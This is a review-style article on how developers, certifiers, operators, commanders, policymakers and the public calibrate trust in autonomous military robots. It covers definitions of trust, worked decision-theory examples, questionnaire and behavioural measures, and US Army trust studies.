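# Calibrating trust in autonomous military robots among developers, certifiers, operators and policymakers

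## What trust in a military robot means and who has to have it

An autonomous military robot, armed or unarmed, senses, decides and acts on some tasks without a person directing each step, so the people who build it, approve it, send it out and work beside it all have to judge how far to depend on it. Researchers treat that judgement as a question of trust. People can err by relying on the robot where it fails, or by leaving it unused when it would have done the job better than they could.

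The Defense Science Board's *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016) describes an unarmed robot and an armed system for mine warfare at sea. The board is a committee that gives the US Secretary of Defense independent advice. The unarmed robot was an autonomous underwater vehicle that searched for mines. To dispose of them, a crewed ship in the minefield steered a second vehicle by remote control. The armed system, still only a proposal in 2016, was a network of smart mines and underwater vehicles that would secretly close a stretch of sea and distinguish fishing boats from warships, with no sailors at risk. The board recommended an experiment in laying mines offensively from such vehicles.

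The vehicles fall at different points on a range from remote control to autonomy. The disposal vehicle is at the remote-control end, because a person steers it. Automated machines are further along and follow fixed rules without deviation. The board defines a system as autonomous when it can put together and choose among different courses of action to reach a goal, using what it has registered about the world, itself and the situation. The search vehicle is towards the autonomous end, but only when searching. The board added that, strictly speaking, nothing is fully autonomous, including people, so it sometimes wrote of autonomous capabilities instead of autonomous systems.

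A US Department of Defense directive of November 2012 made finer distinctions for weapons. With a semi-autonomous weapon, a person selects the specific targets and authorizes the attack. With a human-supervised autonomous weapon, a person can step in and stop an engagement, except in some time-critical attacks. Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and engages targets with no further human action. The smart minefield would be in this last class if it picked out its own ships. In 2016, however, the board found that the vast majority of the department's robots and unmanned vehicles were remotely operated.

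### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

The most widely used definition of trust comes from the study of workplaces. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines it as the willingness of one party "to be vulnerable to the actions of another party". The trusting party expects the other to do a particular thing that matters to it, and is willing to be vulnerable whether or not it can monitor or control the other. Being vulnerable means having something important to lose. Trust in this sense is the willingness to take a risk, and it exists before the risk is taken.

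Mayer and colleagues distinguish trust from predictability. In their example, employees can predict that their boss will always punish the bearer of bad news, and for that reason they will not risk bringing any. Likewise, a robot that always stops when it loses its satellite signal is predictable, but a patrol that needs it to keep moving would be unwise to depend on it.

Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), which is about trust in machines, defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and that person is vulnerable. The agent can be another person or a piece of automation. Both definitions involve vulnerability, but they place trust at different stages in the chain that leads to action. Lee and See borrow a model from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to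 behaviour if circumstances allow. They treat trust as an attitude, whereas a willingness to be vulnerable is closer to an intention. *Trust Us*, a paper that sets out to join the two definitions, proposes that a person weighs trust as an attitude against the risk they perceive, and that trust as an intention is the result. A naval officer with one settled opinion of the search vehicle might be willing to let it clear the way for an empty barge but not for a troopship, because the officer sees more risk in the second case.

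For the robots discussed here, the more useful sense of trust is willingness to be vulnerable to what the machine will do, because the stakes are such a large part of the decision. Trustworthiness is a property of the machine. It is how dependably the system does what it should and avoids what it should not when its intended users use it as intended. Reliance is observable behavior, such as letting the machine do the task or following its advice.

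An invented case shows how trust, trustworthiness and reliance can differ. Suppose the search vehicle finds mines well over flat sand and badly among rocks. One crew has used it only over sand and trusts it highly. They would gladly use it in a rocky strait, where its trustworthiness is low, but the launching crane has jammed, so they send divers and do not rely on the vehicle. A second crew, working over sand, distrusts the vehicle because they have heard bad stories about it. They have no divers and must clear the channel by dawn, so they rely on it completely. Their trust is low, although the vehicle's trustworthiness over sand is high. Anyone who judged trust by counting launches would wrongly conclude that the first crew distrusts the vehicle and the second trusts it.

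Lee and See give general reasons for such gaps. Operators may not have time to engage a system they trust, or the effort of engaging it may outweigh the benefit, and workload and self-confidence also affect the decision. In *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development*, Baltes, Speith and colleagues (2025) criticize studies that measure programmers' trust by how often they accept machine-written code, and point out that many programmers adopt these assistants despite doubting their accuracy. Soldiers have less freedom than programmers to refuse a tool, so use is likely to be an even poorer guide to their trust.

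In a 1997 review, Parasuraman and Riley called overreliance on automation "misuse" and its neglect or underuse "disuse". Misuse leads people to stop monitoring the machine or to slant their decisions towards its output. Lee and See give the example of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew did not intervene when its automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Their example of disuse comes from paper mills, where some operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of their potential benefit.

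Parasuraman and Riley traced disuse mainly to false alarms, which they attributed to designers often neglecting how rare the target is. Suppose a search vehicle examines 1,000 objects on the seabed, of which 5 are mines (the figures are invented). It flags 95% of the mines and wrongly flags 5% of the 995 harmless objects. That gives about 5 true alarms and about 50 false ones, so more than nine in ten alarms are false even though the detector classifies 95% of each group correctly. The crew would have good reason to start ignoring the alarms, but may then sail past a mine. The review also describes automation abuse, in which designers and managers automate a function without due regard for how that affects human performance. This can promote both misuse and disuse among the people who then use the system.

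### Whose trust, and on what evidence

Most research on trust in automation concerns the person at the controls, but the Defense Science Board considered a wider group. It called for trustworthiness to be established at the design stage and for indicators that let people track how it varies in use. It considered both essential for operators and commanders and also "for designers, testers, policy and lawmakers, and the American public". It reasoned that whoever decides to send a system on a mission must trust it, and so must everyone whose decisions affect the many other choices along the way. *Trusting technology to wage war* (2024), an article on the politics of such systems, adds allies and partners, who need confidence in what the others are developing.

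The board warned in its conclusion that over-trust and under-trust will both lead people to misapply these systems. This is more careful than a call for more trust, even though the board wanted the department to adopt autonomy faster and described trust as central to that.

These groups make different decisions. Lyons, Clark and colleagues (2017) observe in *Certifiable Trust in Autonomous Systems* that designers, testers, certifiers and users need widely different evidence before they will trust a system. The table lists what each of the six most important groups decides, what it stands to lose and what evidence it typically has.

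| Group | Decision it takes | What it is vulnerable to | Evidence it sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Which tasks to give the machine, what limits to build in, when to offer it for testing | A flaw that appears only in use, with the redesign, lost contracts and deaths that may follow | Code, training data, simulations and its own trials; little of life in the field |
| Certifier | Whether the system is fit for a stated use, and under what conditions | Having vouched for a system that then fails in a case nobody tested | Test results, analyses and the developer's documents, covering a sample of possible conditions |
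| Operator | Whether to let the machine act now, watch it closely or take over | Injury or death, a failed task, harm to comrades or civilians | The display, training, personal experience and other crews' stories |
| Commander | Whether to send the system on this mission | Losses, a failed mission, and responsibility for what the system does | Approval documents, staff briefings, exercises and operators' reports |
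| Policymaker | Whether to permit and fund the system, and under what rules | Legal and political blame, wasted money, an unintended clash with another state | Summaries, expert advice, official test and incident reports |
| Public | Whether to support, tolerate or oppose its use | Harm done in its name, danger to relatives who serve, the cost | News, official statements and campaigns; almost no test data |

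While an operator needs the robot to work today, in this place, a certifier has to argue with confidence and evidence that it will always behave as intended, as Lyons and colleagues put it, although no one can test every combination of failures. Software that learns and adapts is the hardest part to vouch for, and the operator may never think about it. Certifiers have often made up for gaps in testing by relying on a human to step in. In civil aviation, for example, approval of remotely piloted aircraft depends heavily on the pilot to deal with whatever the tests did not cover. That approach fails when the machine is meant to operate without a pilot. Lyons and colleagues also see a conflict between exhaustive testing, which tries to remove risk, and trust, which means accepting some.

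Commanders face a different risk. In Increment's interview *Can an autonomous weapons system be trusted?*, the philosopher and psychologist David Danks points out that in modern Western militaries the person who deployed an autonomous weapon will be held responsible for its failure. He infers that militaries have a strong reason not to use such weapons unless they really trust them. The inference holds for individual officers in a chain of command that does assign blame, but it is weaker for an institution under pressure from an enemy who already has the weapon.

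The board's list omits the people who live or sail where the robots operate, though they may be more exposed to them than anyone in the table. The skipper of a fishing boat near the smart minefield could be killed if it misidentifies his boat as a warship, but nobody asks whether he is willing to take that risk. Others have accepted it on his behalf. Mayer and colleagues define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable, so by their definition he is vulnerable without trusting the minefield.

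The last column matters because trust can match what a robot deserves with no evidence behind it. Baltes and colleagues report that philosophers distinguish well-grounded trust, which fits what the trusted party deserves, from justified trust, which rests on good evidence. An operator who guesses right about a new robot has well-grounded trust that is not justified. If a commander relies on a thorough test report that someone has falsified, the commander's trust is justified but not well-grounded. Commanders, policymakers and the public mainly face this second risk because they work mostly from other people's accounts.

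The Defense Science Board then listed six barriers to trust, three of which concern the machine itself. The machine may sense and reason differently from people, and so understand a situation differently from its human teammates or reach an answer in a way no human would. It may be unaware of problems in its own state or surroundings, such as a low battery, ice on a wing or a faked GPS signal, and so keep operating outside the conditions its designers assumed. And if it learns in service, its behavior will change in ways that its earlier tests didn't cover.

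The board's remaining barriers concern how people and the machine work together. One is that people may be unable to observe what the machine is doing, predict what it will do next, redirect or stop it when something goes wrong, or audit a record of its reasoning afterwards. Another is that people and the machine may lack a shared understanding of the goal. The board cites airliner accidents of the 1990s in which, for example, the crew was trying to stay on the approach path while the flight computer was executing a go-around, the climb that breaks off a landing. The sixth barrier is a poor interface, such as one that makes people point and click through menus when they have only seconds to act.

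The label "barriers to trust" covers both limits in the robot's abilities and difficulty in seeing what those abilities are. Better self-monitoring or more robust learning makes the robot more trustworthy. A clearer display helps people see the robot's existing abilities, which may make them trust it less. If the search vehicle signals that it has lost track of its position, for example, its crew will rightly trust it less for the next hour.

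### The dispute over trusting machines

Not everyone accepts that the word trust applies to robots as easily as it does to people, which the discussion so far has assumed. Roff and Danks (2018), in *Trust but Verify*, accept one kind of trust in machines but doubt that soldiers can currently have the kind that autonomous weapons require.

The talk slides *How to (Not) Trust an Autonomous Weapons System* distinguish two kinds of trust that soldiers already use. "Thin" trust requires only knowing what the trusted party will do, while "thick" trust requires knowing why. Thin trust suits equipment such as a rifle or a truck, which has to be predictable and reliable in known conditions and whose behaviour has only mechanical causes. Soldiers need thick trust in one another because battle keeps producing situations that no training covered. A soldier who knows a comrade's values and reasons can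 guess what the comrade will do in a situation new to both of them.

Roff and Danks define an autonomous weapon as one that selects its own targets, responds to shifts in context and makes plans beyond its immediate goal. Such a weapon fits neither case. It can do new things even in familiar settings, so soldiers will struggle to predict what it will do. They are also unlikely to know why it acts, because it has no human beliefs or desires and their ordinary way of working out reasons may not apply to it, especially if it learns. Roff and Danks conclude that, for weapons of the near future, more autonomy brings less trust, a result they call paradoxical.

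In the Increment interview, Danks gives the example of someone ordering a robot to clear a room of hostile forces. That person does not know in advance how the robot will move through the room or what it will count as hostile. An enemy can also arrange the scene to deceive the robot, much as strips of tape on a stop sign have led the vision systems of self-driving cars to mistake it for a speed limit sign.

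The argument is most open to challenge where it moves from autonomy to unpredictability. A search vehicle that plans its own route moves unpredictably, but its results may be entirely predictable if it always covers the whole area. Crews could then give it thin trust and care little about the route. Roff and Danks could reply that a weapon's choice of target is itself the result that matters, and that an enemy will work hardest to corrupt that choice. Their case is therefore much stronger for the smart minefield than for the minehunter.

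They do not claim that thick trust in a machine is impossible, but they argue that the way armed forces currently buy weapons, train with them and deploy them rules it out. The slides suggest three remedies, perhaps all needed together: a specialist handler for each system, like the soldiers who work with animals; training alongside the whole unit, in boot camp or on low-stakes missions; and a new process of development and purchase through which everyone involved comes to understand the system and its uses. *What does “trust” mean in relation to AI systems?*, a British training card made with the defence laboratory Dstl, gives the article's remedies as better operator training, transparent design and continuing evaluation, and finds counterparts to each in the Ministry of Defence's November 2024 rules on dependable AI. The British version is easier to write into a rulebook, but it omits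 the handler, who could come to know one machine well.

On a stricter view, trusting a machine is a conceptual mistake. According to Baltes and colleagues, many philosophers define trust as reliance plus something more, often vulnerability to betrayal. A robot that fails has not betrayed its users, because it made no commitment to them and has no goodwill toward them. Some authors add that machines have no emotions and cannot be held responsible. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who sat on the expert group behind the European Commission's guidelines for trustworthy AI, called the idea of trustworthy AI conceptual nonsense and suspected companies of using it to look ethical. If this view is right, people can rely on a robot but can trust only the engineers who made it and the officials who certified it.

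The definition by Mayer and colleagues gives this camp some support. It covers only a trusted party "who is perceived to act and react with volition toward the trustor", which, read strictly, excludes a machine with no will of its own. But the party only has to be perceived as having volition, and Lee and See review evidence that people respond to technology socially, often much as they do to human colleagues. This evidence shows that people do adopt the attitude towards machines, but it cannot show that they are right to, and Metzinger argues that they are not.

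Definitions of trust differ on whether it is compatible with monitoring, which matters for weapons under human supervision. Some philosophers hold that watching someone means withholding trust, because a person who keeps watch can be disappointed but not betrayed. By that standard, an operator with a hand on the stop button does not trust the robot. Mayer and colleagues define trust without regard to monitoring, so the same operator may trust it a good deal. In *Reconciling Trust and Control*, McFarland notes a similar difference between professions. AI developers usually describe the relationship they want in terms of trust, which admits some uncertainty about what the system will do, while lawyers usually ask how responsible humans can keep control.

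An occasional paper from RUSI, the London defence think tank, takes a third position in the dispute by setting a lower bar for trust. It counts people as trusting AI when they hold certain expectations of its behaviour, without requiring the machine to have intentions or morality. It also argues that performance is not enough, and that command structures, culture and leadership have to change before military trust in AI reaches the right level.

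Much of the practical work can go ahead without settling whether a robot can be trusted or only people can. If a minehunting vehicle misses a mine, the ship following it can sink, whether or not the vehicle is capable of betrayal. An observer can ask the crew beforehand how willing they are to use the vehicle, record whether they use it, and compare both with how many mines it finds. None of these steps depends on what kind of thing the vehicle is or whether it has reasons for what it does. The dispute does affect what to investigate after a failure. If only people can be trusted, and a robot passes its tests but kills the wrong crew, the investigation would examine who wrote the tests, what they left out, and whether they told the commander about the omissions.

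## What it means for trust to be at the right level, and how it is measured

Judging whether a crew's trust in a robot matches the robot's record requires a standard for how much trust the record supports. Under a simple rule from decision theory, a person should rely on the robot when its chance of error, multiplied by the harm the error would cause, is lower than the same product for the best alternative. That alternative may be a human team, an older machine or leaving the task undone. The rule is about the choice to rely on the robot, and trust matters because people make that choice based on what they expect the robot to do.

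### The rule applied to a route-clearing robot

Route clearance means finding and disposing of mines and bombs along a road before others use it. In *Human Systems Integration for Human Machine Integrated Formations*, Mezzacappa (2025) lists it among the jobs US soldiers would give to autonomous weapons. As an invented example, suppose a robot successfully clears 95% of routes in open ground and 70% in woodland, while a human team clears 85% in both. Suppose also that 80% of missions are in open ground.

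The robot succeeds on 95% of missions in open ground and 70% of missions in woodland. Since 80% of missions are in open ground, its overall success rate is (0.8 × 95%) + (0.2 × 70%) = 90%. An operator who trusts it at 90% everywhere is therefore right on average. Since the human team's success rate is 85%, she sends the robot every time. That is the right choice in open ground, but it is misuse in woodland, where the robot fails on 6 of every 20 missions and the human team would fail on 3.

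Her policy succeeds on 90% of missions. A unit that never used the robot would succeed on 85%, and one that sent the robot into open ground and people into woodland would succeed on (0.8 × 95%) + (0.2 × 85%) = 93%.

So far, robot and human errors have counted equally. If a robot error is instead twice as bad as a human one, the robot's expected loss per mission in open ground is 0.05 × 2 = 0.10, against 0.15 for the human team, so the robot is still the better choice. If a robot error is three times as bad, the robot's expected loss rises to 0.15 and the two are tied. The table gives the expected loss over 100 missions under each policy, counting one human error as 1.

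| Cost of a robot error | Robot everywhere | Humans everywhere | Robot in open ground, humans in woodland |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 15 | 5 |
| 1 | 10 | 15 | 7 |
| 2 | 20 | 15 | 11 |
| 3 | 30 | 15 | 15 |

The robot's overall error rate is 10% and the team's is 15%, so an operator who cannot tell the two kinds of terrain apart should stop using the robot once its errors are more than 1.5 times as harmful as human errors. An operator who can tell them apart can keep using it in open ground until the ratio reaches 3.

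The ratio can also fall below 1, because setting off a bomb may destroy a robot but kill a soldier. If a robot error is less than half as bad as a human one, the rule favours sending the robot even in woodland, and doing so is no longer misuse. Testing the robot cannot settle this ratio, since it depends partly on how people weigh soldiers' lives, civilians' lives and equipment. A commander and a policymaker who agree on every success rate may still reasonably disagree about when to send the robot.

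### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Researchers use "calibration" to mean the match between trust and trustworthiness. Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues (2023), in *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*, trace the term to the 1990s and found that writers still disagree about it. In 1994, Bauhs and Cooke compared a system's reliability with how far people relied on it, while Lee and Moray compared a machine's capability with how far people trusted it. A crew can pass one of these tests and fail the other, as the case of the minehunting vehicle and the jammed crane showed.

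Resolution is how finely an operator's trust varies with the robot's trustworthiness from one situation to the next. The operator who trusts the route-clearing robot at 90% everywhere has perfect calibration on average but no resolution. Good resolution doesn't guarantee good decisions either. Another operator might trust the robot at 80% in open ground and 55% in woodland. He gets the 25-point gap between the terrains exactly right, but he underrates the robot by 15 points in each. Because both figures are below 85%, he never sends it, and his unit does no better than one without a robot. A colleague who trusts it at 90% and 75% is wrong about both terrains, but she chooses correctly every time and gets the full 93%.

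Specificity is the degree to which a person's trust varies between parts of a system, or from one moment to another, instead of applying to the system as a whole. An operator with specific trust might let a robot drive itself but check everything its bomb detector reports. In a group of robots, the operator might trust one less than the others if it performs worse.

*Evaluating factors that affect trust calibration* (Shaw, 2022) reports an experiment for the US Air Force in which 161 students supervised four simulated drones while software labelled the vehicles below as enemy or friendly. The students could look at a photograph for up to 2.5 seconds before answering, or accept the label without looking. For some students, one drone's labels were right only 70% of the time, while the other three drones made no mistakes. Students who did not know the accuracy rates gave all four drones similar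 trust ratings and checked them about equally often, so the unreliable drone lowered their trust in the other three. Students who knew the rates and got feedback after each answer gave ratings closer to each drone's actual reliability. Their performance changed much less, which suggests that the information improved their ratings of the drones more than their use of them.

Experience may help people judge which machines to trust, even where information does not. According to PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics*, experienced fighter pilots could tell reliable drones from unreliable ones. Results from students may therefore understate trained crews' ability to make this distinction.

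### Questionnaires

Most researchers measure trust by asking people about it. The best-known instrument is a checklist that Jian and colleagues published in 2000. It has 12 statements, some expressing trust and some distrust, which people rate from 1 to 7. Researchers either combine the answers into one score or score trust and distrust separately. On Schaefer's 2016 scale for robots, people estimate what percentage of the time a robot will, for example, function successfully or act consistently.

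These questionnaires are inexpensive, and they measure an attitude that may not show in behaviour. *A Review on Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Rezaei Khavas, 2021) also describes several weaknesses. People may shape their answers, knowingly or not, to suit the experimenter. They tend to report more trust in a robot when nothing is at stake than they show when they face a real risk. Most studies also give the questionnaire only once, at the end, so they miss how trust changes during the study.

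The scores and the robot's record are also in different units. An average of 5 out of 7 on the checklist does not correspond to a particular expected success rate, so nobody can say whether 5 is too high for a robot that succeeds 90% of the time. Schaefer's percentages are closer to an expected success rate, but they average many qualities of a robot and do not forecast its performance on one task in one kind of terrain. Questionnaires are better at showing that one group trusts a robot more than another does, or that trust fell after an accident, than at showing whether either level was right.

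### Behaviour

Researchers can instead measure trust by watching what people do. They count how often operators take over from the machine, check its work and follow its advice, and they time how long operators leave it running. These measures do not depend on what people say about themselves. However, Rezaei Khavas points out that the researcher has to decide which actions count as trust, and that decision can be wrong.

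In Shaw's second experiment, thirty people each received $50 and defended an airspace with four simulated drones, while an autonomous partner defended the neighbouring zone with four more. Some would lose $10 if they scored below a set standard, and others would lose $40. Those with $40 at risk intervened more often in the partner's zone. Shaw treats interventions as a sign of low trust and concludes that people may rely too little on automation when the stakes are high.

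The counts don't settle that, because people with more to lose may have thought just as well of the partner but been less willing to risk relying on it. It is also unclear whether they intervened too much. The larger penalty applied no matter who let the enemy through, so it did not make the partner's errors worse relative to the participant's own. Under the decision rule, it therefore gave no reason to change who did the work, though it may have justified working harder. But more enemies got through the partner's zone than through the participants' own, so some of the help may have been needed. Finding out would require knowing what would have happened without each takeover.

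### Why what people say and what they do come apart

Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, tested whether people who score higher on trust questionnaires use automation more, as they would if questionnaires and behaviour measured the same thing. At the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory, 17 Army aviators, with an average of almost 2,200 flight hours, each completed four five-minute trials, handling four tasks at once, such as tracking a target and managing resources. They could hand any task to automation, either on their own initiative or when prompted. The automation was 70% reliable in half the trials and 90% in the other half. After each trial, the aviators filled in the 12-item checklist.

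The aviators' scores did not predict how much they used the automation, and they used it at similar rates whether it was 70% or 90% reliable. Task and workload mattered more. They handed over tracking and resource management more readily than communications or system monitoring, and they were more likely to accept a prompt when their workload was high.

Ranes and colleagues call this a gap between belief and behaviour. But with 17 people, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate link, and five minutes may be too short to notice the difference between 70% and 90% reliability. The similar rates of use could also reflect good judgement, since task scores rose with use of the automation. If handling four tasks by hand is worse than handing one to a system that is right 70% of the time, the decision rule favours using the automation at both levels.

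Older evidence supports this. In a study by Bauhs and Cooke, described by Mehrotra and colleagues, giving people information about an expert system improved their estimates of its reliability but barely changed their willingness to take its advice. This is partly because use depends on more than trust, as it did for the minehunting crews, and partly because some of the trust people state is not based on their own experience of the machine.

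In 2020, a platoon at Fort Carson in Colorado tested armed robotic vehicles that soldiers controlled from inside another armoured vehicle. *Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles* (Brewer, Baker and colleagues, 2022) reports how the crews rated the robots on a scale from 1 to 7. The average rating for trustworthiness was 1.57 among operators and 3.50 among gunners, both below the neutral score of 4. Yet the four crews reached the qualifying standard in 23 of 28 live-fire engagements. They performed many tasks by hand, so the results are weak evidence of whether the autonomy deserved better ratings. The gunners rated the autonomous driving 2.00 although they never used it. Brewer and colleagues suspect that the gunners picked up this opinion from the operators.

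### Scores that separate correct from incorrect reliance

Trust scores and usage counts don't show whether people relied on the machine at the right times. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that tried to measure this directly. In most of them, a person makes a judgement, sees the machine's advice and then decides again. If the first judgement and the advice disagree and one of them is right, there are four possible outcomes, which *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) names as follows.

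| Who was right at first | Person switches to the machine's answer | Person keeps their own answer |
|---|---|---|
| The machine | Correct AI reliance | Incorrect self-reliance |
| The person | Over-reliance | Correct self-reliance |

*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas for two scores. Both exclude cases in which the person and the machine agree from the start, because nobody can tell whether the person relied on the machine. Relative AI reliance is how often the person switched to the machine's answer when the person was initially wrong and the machine was right. Relative self-reliance is how often the person kept their own answer when they were initially right and the machine was wrong.

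Suppose two operators judge whether roadside objects are bombs, and each disagrees with the robot 30 times. In each operator's 30 cases, the robot is right in 20 and the operator in 10. Both operators switch to the robot's answer 15 times, so by a simple count they rely on it equally. The first operator switches in 10 of the 20 cases where the robot is right and in 5 of the 10 where it is wrong. She scores 50% on switching when the robot is right and 50% on keeping her own answer when it is wrong, and she judges 15 of the 30 objects correctly. The second switches in 15 of the 20 cases and in none of the 10, so he scores 75% and 100% on these measures and judges 25 objects correctly.

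These scores require a known correct answer and a judgement that the person made before receiving the advice. An experimenter can arrange both, but a patrol under fire usually has neither. A robot that acts on its own also gives no advice to accept or refuse. The evidence comes mostly from people unlike soldiers. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were novices.

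A deeper objection to judging reliance by how each case turned out is that good decisions can have bad outcomes. Even in open ground, the route-clearing robot fails on 5% of missions. Each of those failures would look like over-reliance, although sending the robot was the right decision given everything the operator could have known. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) point out a resulting contradiction in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. When people with an AI adviser do worse than the AI alone, they seem to have relied on it too little, but when individual cases are counted, most of the loss often comes from accepting its wrong answers.

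Guo and colleagues instead compare people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and always picks the option with the better expected payoff. They divide a person's shortfall into reliance loss, which comes from following the machine too often or too seldom overall, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it in the wrong cases. To separate the two, they calculate the best payoff anyone could get while following the machine exactly as often as the person did. Reliance loss is the ideal payoff minus this figure, and discrimination loss is this figure minus the person's actual payoff.

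The method was built for advice, but the same arithmetic works for choosing whom to send to clear a route. The ideal operator sends the robot on 80% of missions, all of them in open ground, and succeeds on 93%. An operator who always sends the robot succeeds on 90%, and her 3-point shortfall is all reliance loss. Another operator sends the robot on 80% of missions but chooses them by a rota that ignores the terrain. He succeeds on (0.8 × 90%) + (0.2 × 85%) = 89%. Because he uses the robot as often as the ideal operator does, his 4-point shortfall is all discrimination loss, and it is larger than the shortfall of the operator who over-relies on the robot.

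These labels can mislead, however. The operator who always sends the robot has an accurate view of its overall success rate, so telling her that it succeeds 90% of the time would change nothing. Her mistake is not distinguishing woodland from open ground, which is a lack of resolution, but the method counts the resulting loss as reliance loss.

### The US Army's live and virtual measurements

None of these methods was designed for soldiers using weapons. In 2023 the US Department of Defense set up the Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation, and the Army's Tactical Behavior Research Laboratory in New Jersey took on measuring trust in armed autonomous systems for the center. Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues describe this work in *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) and argue that existing questionnaires are too general for weapons in battle, and that researchers had validated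 them mainly on civilians or on young military personnel with little experience of soldiers' operations.

The laboratory collected data from 114 soldiers, most of them infantry, at six events. Thirteen took part in a table-top war game, first without robots and then with the armed four-legged robots and drones that the Army might have in 2030 and 2040. Ten watched demonstrations of drones. Eighteen gave their views during a three-week exercise in which units fought each other by day and night with simulated ammunition. Eleven of these belonged to a platoon that used an armed drone, and they completed questionnaires before and after training, after platoon missions and after company missions. Twenty-three took part in an event that linked new sensors, weapons and vehicles in one network. At live-fire events, 18 soldiers used a drone that dropped training rounds and 6 used an armed four-legged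 robot.

The remaining 26 soldiers worked in a virtual environment with the same terrain, controllers and types of weapon. The researchers built in difficulties and mistakes they had seen in the war game and the live exercise. They recorded how well the soldiers performed and how much they relied on the machines, and also used questionnaires and group discussions.

Each of the two settings provides what the other lacks. In a virtual copy, researchers can decide when a robot fails, repeat the same ambush for every soldier and log each takeover. A live exercise includes weather, fatigue and unplanned breakdowns. The drone trial at the live-fire event ended when all three drones had broken, and because of a malfunction, only four of the six soldiers finished a round of practice with the four-legged robot.

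A simulation that reproduces the terrain accurately can still misrepresent the robot, though. If the simulated robot performs better or worse than the real one, soldiers will learn a level of trust that is wrong for the real one. An earlier Army simulation addressed this problem by running the real vehicle's autonomy software in a laboratory, according to the U.S. Army's *Research suggests Soldiers, AI are trusting one another*.

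The findings published so far are mostly about the questionnaire the laboratory wrote to measure trust. Among other things, it asks soldiers to choose between an AI and a "battle buddy" in situations where people could die. The researchers analysed the answers from three of the events, which had involved 67 soldiers, and found four groups of questions whose answers were correlated. One group concerned following the plan and working properly, one negligence and danger, and one how the device compared with a soldier. The fourth consisted of positive questions about trust, but it ran in the opposite direction from what the researchers expected. They concluded that this version of the questionnaire may not be a clear measure of trust and attributed some of the problem to confusing questions. The 2025 paper gives no results on how far soldiers relied on the virtual weapons, so it cannot show whether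 the questionnaire predicts behaviour or whether the virtual copy predicts the live exercise.

Barth (2026), reporting from the arsenal where the laboratory is based, writes that it still combines performance, opinions and bodily measurements. The value of bodily measurements for measuring trust is disputed. Ranes and colleagues also recorded heart activity and eye movements, but left them out of their trust measures because they considered such signals to track stress.

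In a companion paper, *Soldier Perspectives in AI and Autonomous Systems*, Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues (2025) come closer to asking what level of trust soldiers think is right. Twenty-two soldiers stated how confident an AI would have to be, at various stages from finding a target to attacking it, before they acted on its output. The average was between 70% and 80%. In written answers to a separate survey, some soldiers wanted at least 90% accuracy in telling friend from foe, and some wanted 100%.

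Under the decision rule, a threshold of 75% implies that a wrongful shot is three times as bad as letting an enemy go. This assumes that 75% confidence means the AI is right three times in four, so that firing is wrong a quarter of the time and holding fire is wrong three-quarters of the time. A threshold of 90% implies a ratio of nine to one. A threshold of 100% implies that no military gain could justify any risk of hitting the wrong person, and a soldier who applied it would never fire. The average also mixes attacks with harmless steps such as pointing a camera, for which a lower threshold makes sense. The survey had 22 respondents, and Mezzacappa and colleagues advise caution about the figures.

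### If nobody knows how trustworthy the robot is

A sceptic could object that the route-clearing example assumes operators know the robot's exact success rate on each kind of terrain, which nobody does. Tests cover a limited sample of conditions, enemies change their methods, and a software update can suddenly change how the robot performs. If the robot's trustworthiness is unknown, there seems to be no level for trust to match.

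For many decisions, a rough estimate of the robot's success rate is enough. If robot and human errors are equally harmful, the operator only has to know whether the robot's success rate in open ground is above 85%, not whether it is 88% or 98%. The margin for error in the estimate shrinks as robot errors become more harmful, because the threshold rises to 92.5% when they are twice as harmful as human ones and to 95% when they are three times as harmful. The objection is therefore strongest for weapons, where a mistake can do serious harm and a small error in the estimate can reverse the decision.

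The rule also applies when the operator doesn't know how reliable the robot is. Suppose nobody has tried it in snow, and she thinks it equally likely that it succeeds there 95% of the time or 65%. Her average expectation is 80%, so with equal costs she should send the human team. Even if the robot later turns out to be excellent in snow, her decision was justified by the evidence she had. A 2008 study of an aid for identifying friend and foe in combat, cited by Mehrotra and colleagues, found that people who did not know the aid's reliability relied on it less than people who did. Trials are also more useful when the operator is this uncertain. A few practice runs in snow, with nobody following behind, could show which figure is closer to the truth.

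There is no single right level of trust. Trusting the robot at 90% overall is correct, and so is trusting it at 95% in open ground and 70% in woodland. Someone who could tell wet woodland from dry might replace the 70% with two figures that are also correct. The right level depends on which differences people can recognise before the mission starts. Guo and colleagues allow for this by comparing people's decisions with the best decision possible given the available information.

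The objection is most serious for measurement. Nobody can score an operator's calibration without knowing how often the robot succeeds. In the experiments described above, the researchers knew the success rate because they had programmed it, at 70% and 90% for the aviators and at 70% and 100% for the drones. The papers on Fort Carson and on the later Army programme report how soldiers rated the machines, but they give no success rate for the autonomy to compare with the ratings. Razin and Alexander (2024), in *Developing AI Trust*, urge military testers to look beyond the technology to how people come to trust it. That may explain a low rating, but it cannot show whether the rating was too low. The soldiers in the Army surveys asked for much the same figures. They wanted to know how often a system had succeeded and failed on similar missions, and to see test results from people with no stake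 in the outcome.

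## How developers make a robot's abilities and limits visible

A robot's developers are usually the first to know how often it succeeds and where it fails. They control how much of this others can see by choosing what the robot records, what appears on its display and which failures go into the manual. Certifiers run their own tests and crews gain experience, but both start with what the developer has given them. If the developer hasn't measured how a robot performs in woodland and shared the result, the crew may not find out that it performs badly there until they lose a vehicle.

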